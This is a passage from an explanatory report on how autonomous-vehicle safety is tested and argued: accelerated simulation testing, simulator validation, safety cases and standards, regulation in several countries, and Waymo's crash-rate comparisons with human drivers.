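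In a series of 1,000 tests, there is a 99.9% chance that the lorry never appears. The estimate is then about 20 crashes per million, and the confidence interval looks narrow because the cut-in crashes all have the same small weight. In the remaining 0.1% of series, a single crash with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 10,000 per million. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every one is too low. Testers can prevent such large weights by drawing half of the drives from ordinary traffic, so that no weight exceeds 2. A series of 1,000 tests would still probably miss the lorry, but testers would know that it was at least half as likely to appear in each test as in ordinary traffic.

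If the test traffic can never produce the lorry, the estimate is biased, because importance sampling requires *q*(*x*) to be above zero for every possible drive that could end in a crash.

No weighting can account for situations missing from the traffic model, because their probability *P*(*x*) is zero. The experiments varied vehicle movements and road layouts, but not the weather or temporary changes such as roadworks. They could not estimate how often a car would hit a motorcyclist lying in the road, because the model contained no such motorcyclist.

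### A newer version of the test

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader test, developed by several of the same researchers, for independent assessors to use. To make simulated drivers crash in realistic ways, the researchers give each driver a small probability, at every step, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjust the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crashes matches real statistics.

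*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The rates agree partly because the researchers had tuned the model to crash statistics. The comparison also concerns crashes between human drivers, whereas the test has to predict how people behave around an automated car.

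A newer version of Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity. Its estimated crash rate was 3,010 crashes per million miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. For a car this unsafe, ordinary simulated traffic would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles. The result is therefore little evidence of how accurate the accelerated test would be for a car as safe as a human driver, and testers would need the test most for such a car.

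The test succeeded more clearly at finding faults. In one small roundabout, a vehicle edging in from the side made Autoware plan a new path and then stop permanently. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

The program chooses its dangerous manoeuvres by estimating which ones would make a human driver crash. This works less well if the car under test fails in situations that people handle safely, because the program is not designed to make those situations more common. As in the earlier track experiment, the researchers also gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic sensor data and unrealistic human behaviour remain major obstacles.

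They also tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its driving software on the track, using a dummy vehicle that turned across its path and a dummy child that crossed the road. It passed all ten cases. They present this only as a demonstration. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, the zero-failure calculation would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below 26%.

### Checking a simulator against the road

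Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates in the simulator and on the road. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The tester wants to be 95% confident that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. The measured difference is 1.15 points, with a standard error of 0.88, which gives only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails the check. After engineers improve it, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, or 2.9%, and just passes.

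The same check is almost useless for crashes that occur once in a million scenarios. Five hundred road scenarios would almost certainly contain none, so a simulator in which crashes are impossible would appear to match the road data perfectly. A tolerance of two percentage points would also be 20,000 times the crash rate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They add that two similar rates can result from very different failures, and that overlooking a real danger is much worse than simulating one that never occurs on the road.

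Checking near misses instead gives a larger sample, but *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the relationship between near misses and crashes depends on the setting and on how a near miss is defined. Vehicles often come within 1.5 seconds of a collision and still avoid it. A simulator could therefore reproduce the number of close encounters correctly but be wrong about how many end in a crash.

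A simulator could also reproduce how often each condition occurs but not how often they occur together. Li and colleagues explain that simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently. Suppose slippery roads, poor visibility and late braking each occur in 1% of simulated driving. If they are independent, all three occur together once per million cases. But on real roads, heavy rain causes both slipperiness and poor visibility, and drivers who can't see well tend to brake late. If half of slippery driving also has poor visibility, and drivers brake late in 5% of those cases, the combination occurs 250 times per million.

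Recent work uses records of real crashes to correct such errors. CrashSim, the system in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), looks up real crashes that resemble the current simulated scene and uses them to guide what the simulated drivers do next. This should make the simulated crashes more realistic, but it can't supply types of crash missing from the records, including any that only automated cars have.

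To check a simulator directly against fatal crashes, testers would need the hundreds of millions of road miles that simulation was supposed to replace. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend combining the statistical comparison with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models. They also recommend repeating the comparison as the cars accumulate miles in service, and withdrawing approval of the simulator if the results no longer agree.

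## From test results to a road-safety case

Crash estimates, simulator checks and driving records each provide part of the evidence on whether a car is safe enough for public roads. Developers combine them in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on new United Nations rules, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Waymo's main claim is that its cars can drive without a human and pose no unreasonable risk. A claim that broad needs support from many smaller ones, and a claim about a training method would be one of them.

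### A claim about merges

The claim "Retraining with cooperating test traffic reduces crashes at merges" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which merges it covers, what the retrained policy is compared with, or whether crashes may increase elsewhere. A testable claim might compare version A of a driving policy with version B, which was retrained with cooperating test traffic. It could state that B crashes at most half as often as A per merge on dry highway ramps, and no more often than A in other driving.

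The argument is that the test traffic exposed real weaknesses in version A, that retraining removed them without creating others, and that what happens in the simulator also happens on the road. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold, so the argument needs several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What engineers do | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Freeze version A, and train a version C for equally long on ordinary merges | Crediting cooperation with the effect of extra training |
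| Independent situations | Test all three versions on merges from another source, such as reconstructed crashes | Mistaking knowledge of the attackers' habits for better driving |
| New failures elsewhere | Compare versions A and B in all other driving | Exchanging crashes at merges for crashes at junctions |
| Simulator validation | Compare simulated merges with recorded ones | Measuring a gain that exists only in the simulator |
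| Track tests | Drive version B in a real car among dummy or virtual vehicles | Overlooking delays in the brakes, steering or computer |
| Staged release | Start with a few supervised cars, then remove the supervision and add cars | Exposing a whole city to an undiscovered fault |
| Monitoring | Count crashes and near misses per merge, and start a new count after each major update | Relying on results that no longer apply |

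Without version C, engineers could easily overstate the benefit of cooperation. If version A crashes 20 times per million merges, version C 12 times and version B 10 times, the claim that crashes have halved is true, but ordinary retraining achieved 80% of the reduction.

Checking for new failures is just as important, because retraining can cause more failures than it fixes, as it did in Guan and Li's experiment. CoCoMagic, one of the methods Song and colleagues reviewed, searches for scenes in which two versions of a driving system differ most in the rules they break. The carmaker's practitioners thought it could help them test successive versions.

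Staged release limits the harm from a fault but is slow to reveal a rare one. If a fault injures someone once every 2 million miles, 20 cars that each drive 200 miles a day will take 500 days on average to reveal it. A thousand such cars will take ten days, but all thousand will have the fault during that time.

### Where the published evidence stops

None of the four collaborative methods has published evidence of every kind in the table.

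| Method | How far the evidence goes | What is missing next |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating test traffic | Crashes of a frozen policy in simulation | A comparison of policies retrained with and without cooperation |
| Many drivers learning together | Tests in unfamiliar simulators and among recorded drivers | A measured benefit in a real car |
| Experience shared across a fleet | Simulated comparisons with separate learning | A separate test of rare driving situations |
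| Checks between cars | Simulation, and proofs for simplified cars | Tests among human drivers whom the checker's model does not describe |

Retraining against simulated attackers has reached the test track at Mcity, but the University of Michigan's announcement included no baseline for comparison. Safety layers on single cars have gone furthest, because Waymo and others use them on public roads. This shows that the layers are practical, but the companies have not published how many crashes the layers prevent.

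Research has concentrated on finding failures. Of the 17 studies that Song and colleagues selected, 16 generate dangerous test scenes and only one addresses how to tell when testing is complete. Five practitioners at the carmaker had rated 12 open questions for importance and urgency on a five-point scale. The question of how to argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete tied for first, with an average of 4.4. The credibility of simulators scored 4.2, and reusing safety evidence after updates scored 3.8.

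### Hazards that nobody has thought of

It is difficult to argue that a list of dangerous situations is complete, because some may not have been identified by anyone. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm that a car causes when all its parts work as designed, for example because its policy misjudges an unusual merge. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

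Cooperating test traffic can uncover unknown hazards, and retraining can then make them less dangerous. But the number of hazards found does not show how many remain. Recordings of ordinary driving allow a rough estimate of how likely a new kind of failure is. If 10,000 randomly chosen merges contain five kinds of failure that each occurred exactly once, the chance that the next merge brings a new kind is about 5 in 10,000. This method, called the Good–Turing estimate, does not work for adversarial tests, because the attackers determine which situations arise.

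ISO 34502, also from 2022, narrows the problem for highway driving. Engineers systematically derive scenarios from what can go wrong in perception, surrounding traffic and vehicle control. They concentrate on reasonably foreseeable crashes that a competent, careful human driver could prevent. The systematic method makes it harder to overlook a combination of familiar causes, but the scenarios will still omit any cause that nobody foresaw.

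UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case but prescribes no test or crash rate. Philip Koopman led the drafting. Developers must work through long lists of possible hazards, have the case assessed independently, and choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption after release. For the merge claim, they could count how often a vehicle ahead brakes harder than any vehicle did in training. If something unexpected happens on the road, they should revise the safety case as well as the software.

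### What a proof contributes

A formal proof can support part of a safety case. If it shows that a certain kind of crash is impossible under stated assumptions, the probability of such a crash is limited by

$$P(\text{crash}) \le P(\text{an assumption fails}) + P(\text{a fault in the car})$$

A safety layer might provably prevent the car from running into the vehicle ahead at a merge, provided that vehicle never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. If this assumption fails in 10 merges per million and sensor or software faults affect another 5, the proof limits these crashes to 15 per million merges. Most violations of the assumption will not end in a crash, so the true crash rate may be much lower, and engineers need less driving to measure violations than crashes.

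The proof does not provide either of the two probabilities on the right. It also cannot show that a policy will handle an unfamiliar scene well, because that would require a complete mathematical description of good driving, which nobody has.

### Who judges the case

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems were adopted in June 2026. The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. Both rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Manufacturers must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises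 the text for countries without a common approval system. Alvarez (2026), in *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles*, adds that independent auditors must examine manufacturers' safety management and that manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible.

Under the 1958 agreement that governs UN Regulation 185, a national approval authority judges the manufacturer's evidence, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept its decision. New regulations under this agreement take effect no sooner than six months after the UN notifies the agreement's members, so Regulation 185 was not yet in force at the beginning of December 2026. A manufacturer that changes an approved vehicle normally has to inform the authority, which decides whether the approval still holds. It is less clear how large a software update must be to require a new assessment.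 According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group lists "system updates and thresholds" as further work.

The experts are also still discussing what a car must respond to. In May 2026 they considered a proposal to count animals as road users, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the beginning of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

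In Great Britain, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether to authorise a self-driving vehicle under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", remains responsible for how the vehicle drives, including after an update. The Secretary of State can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle no longer meets the requirements. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

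In the United States, a car can go into service without federal approval of its safety case. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which do not include a general test of automated driving. Some states, including California, issue their own permits. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and require a recall if it finds a safety defect. Software updates need no federal approval either, so NHTSA became involved in Waymo's school-bus failures only after the update that caused them was on the road.

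Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA under a standing order, whose third amendment took effect after 16 June 2025, according to Waymo (2025). On 31 July 2026 NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case as a possible chapter and gives 31 July 2027 as the deadline for comments. The United States helped lead the work on the second UN text, the Global Technical Regulation. A country that votes for such a text must submit it to its own rule-making process but does not have to adopt it.

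China also helped lead that work, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which automated vehicle models may enter the market and has admitted some through pilot programmes. Its 2021 rules forbid companies to add or update automated-driving functions by software download without approval. A retrained merge policy could therefore need the ministry's approval in China but no federal approval in the United States.

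### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

Waymo's driving record is the largest body of public evidence from cars without a human driver. By the end of June 2026, its driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

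| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −99% to −85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −85% to −79% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −85% to −77% |

The published reductions imply about 3 Waymo crashes in the first category, 183 in the second and 80 in the third. The intervals in the table follow from these counts if crashes are independent and the human rates are exact. They therefore account for chance variation in the crash counts but not for errors in the human benchmark.

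To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers divided the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles that people drove. They used data from the counties where Waymo operates and left out freeways. They raised the injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, but made no such correction to the other benchmarks.

The comparison uses crashed vehicles instead of crashes because a crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population, but a crash between a robotaxi and a human driver usually involves only one from Waymo's fleet. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make its cars look worse than they are.

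The researchers also adjusted for where the cars drive. The benchmark is

$$B = \sum_j m_j h_j$$

where *m*ⱼ is the share of Waymo's miles in area *j* and *h*ⱼ is the human crash rate there. In an imaginary city, people crash 6 times per million miles in the centre and 2 times in the suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles there needs a benchmark of 4.8. With 2.4 crashes per million miles, it would be 14% better than the city average but 50% better than people driving in the same places.

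The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, then counted 64 Waymo crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

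The 68% reduction has a range of about 60% to 76% after allowing for chance in the 64 crashes. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies, because they do not publish their driverless mileage and the federal order does not require them to.

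### Criticisms and replies

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without modern safety features. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its service's effect on present traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which, over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. This suggests that the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference, but the comparison still includes impaired drivers.

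The correction for unreported injuries is uncertain because it relies on a national estimate. Removing it would lower the human benchmark by about a third, but Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo's injury crash rate may also be lower because an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is similar.

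Other conditions are harder to adjust for. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data is an annual average and does not show when people drove. The cities covered also had very little snow, so the comparison offers no evidence about merging on packed snow.

Andrew Hawkins of The Verge reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Crash reports seldom show when a robotaxi blocks an intersection or delays an ambulance. Waymo replies that the comparison includes collisions with its stopped cars, but this does not measure the harm from delays. The comparison also leaves out crashes without contact with the Waymo car, such as one caused by a driver swerving around it. Waymo excludes them because the police data used for human drivers does not count untouched vehicles either.

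Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison. Its results also combine miles from many versions of its software. Waymo defends this by saying that researchers commonly pool versions of a safety technology, that most of the miles are recent, and that it assesses each new release separately before deployment. The pooled record is good evidence that the service has reduced crashes so far, but less direct evidence about the current software.

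### What an average hides

A car can have a low crash rate and still drive very poorly in a rare situation. For example, a situation that occurs once every 10 million miles, and in which the car injures someone half the time, would account for about 14 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes in 271 million miles. Preventing those crashes would improve the reduction relative to human drivers only from 82.1% to 83.5%. A failure without a collision, such as illegally passing a school bus, would not appear in the crash rate.

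Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The rear-end figure includes crashes in which human drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind, so it does not isolate mistakes by the driving policy. Both categories are too broad to show how the cars handle an unfamiliar merge.

Because the record covers the whole service, it also cannot isolate the effect of a training method. To measure that effect, a company would have to run two versions that differ only in training. If the new method reduced injury crashes by a fifth from Waymo's present rate, each version would need to drive more than 500 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing only merges could take less driving if the method had a large effect there, but the company would first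 need a reliable count of merges.

### A model of a careful driver

When crashes are too rare to count, developers can ask what a good human driver would have done in a particular scene. Waymo has long used a model called NIEON, which estimates when an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict would react. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) placed NIEON and Waymo's driving system in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes. In 16 conflicts started by another road user, Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. Waymo's system had the lower risk in every case, though 16 reconstructions cannot represent all fatal crashes.

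In June 2026, Waymo (2026) presented a successor, the Reference Driver (ReD), developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD also models how a driver chooses between braking, swerving and doing both, and how the driver might avoid the conflict in the first place. It runs automatically, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenes without people labeling each one.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) describe the underlying method in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The simulated driver judges another vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast its image grows. It then imagines several paths the vehicle might take, at first favouring those that obey the rules of the road. If events keep turning out worse than expected, a measure of surprise accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and the driver makes a new plan.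 For example, if the threshold is 1, a car that suddenly enters the lane and adds 0.25 to the total at each step triggers a new plan after four steps, while a slowly drifting car that adds 0.05 takes twenty.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match how people behaved when a vehicle ahead braked and when an oncoming vehicle crossed into their lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third situation, in which a vehicle turned into the driver's path at an intersection. The model closely reproduced the main findings from human drivers, including when they responded and which manoeuvre they chose. This result is encouraging for scenes outside the model's original data, but one new situation is a small test for a model meant to judge many kinds of rare event. In all three situations, the other vehicle did not react to the driver, whereas drivers at a merge adjust to each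 other.

ReD alone also cannot define careful driving, because matching how people behave in a driving simulator does not establish how well a competent driver should behave. Waymo is discussing such models with regulators and standards bodies. It has also released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can test how much ReD's results depend on its settings.
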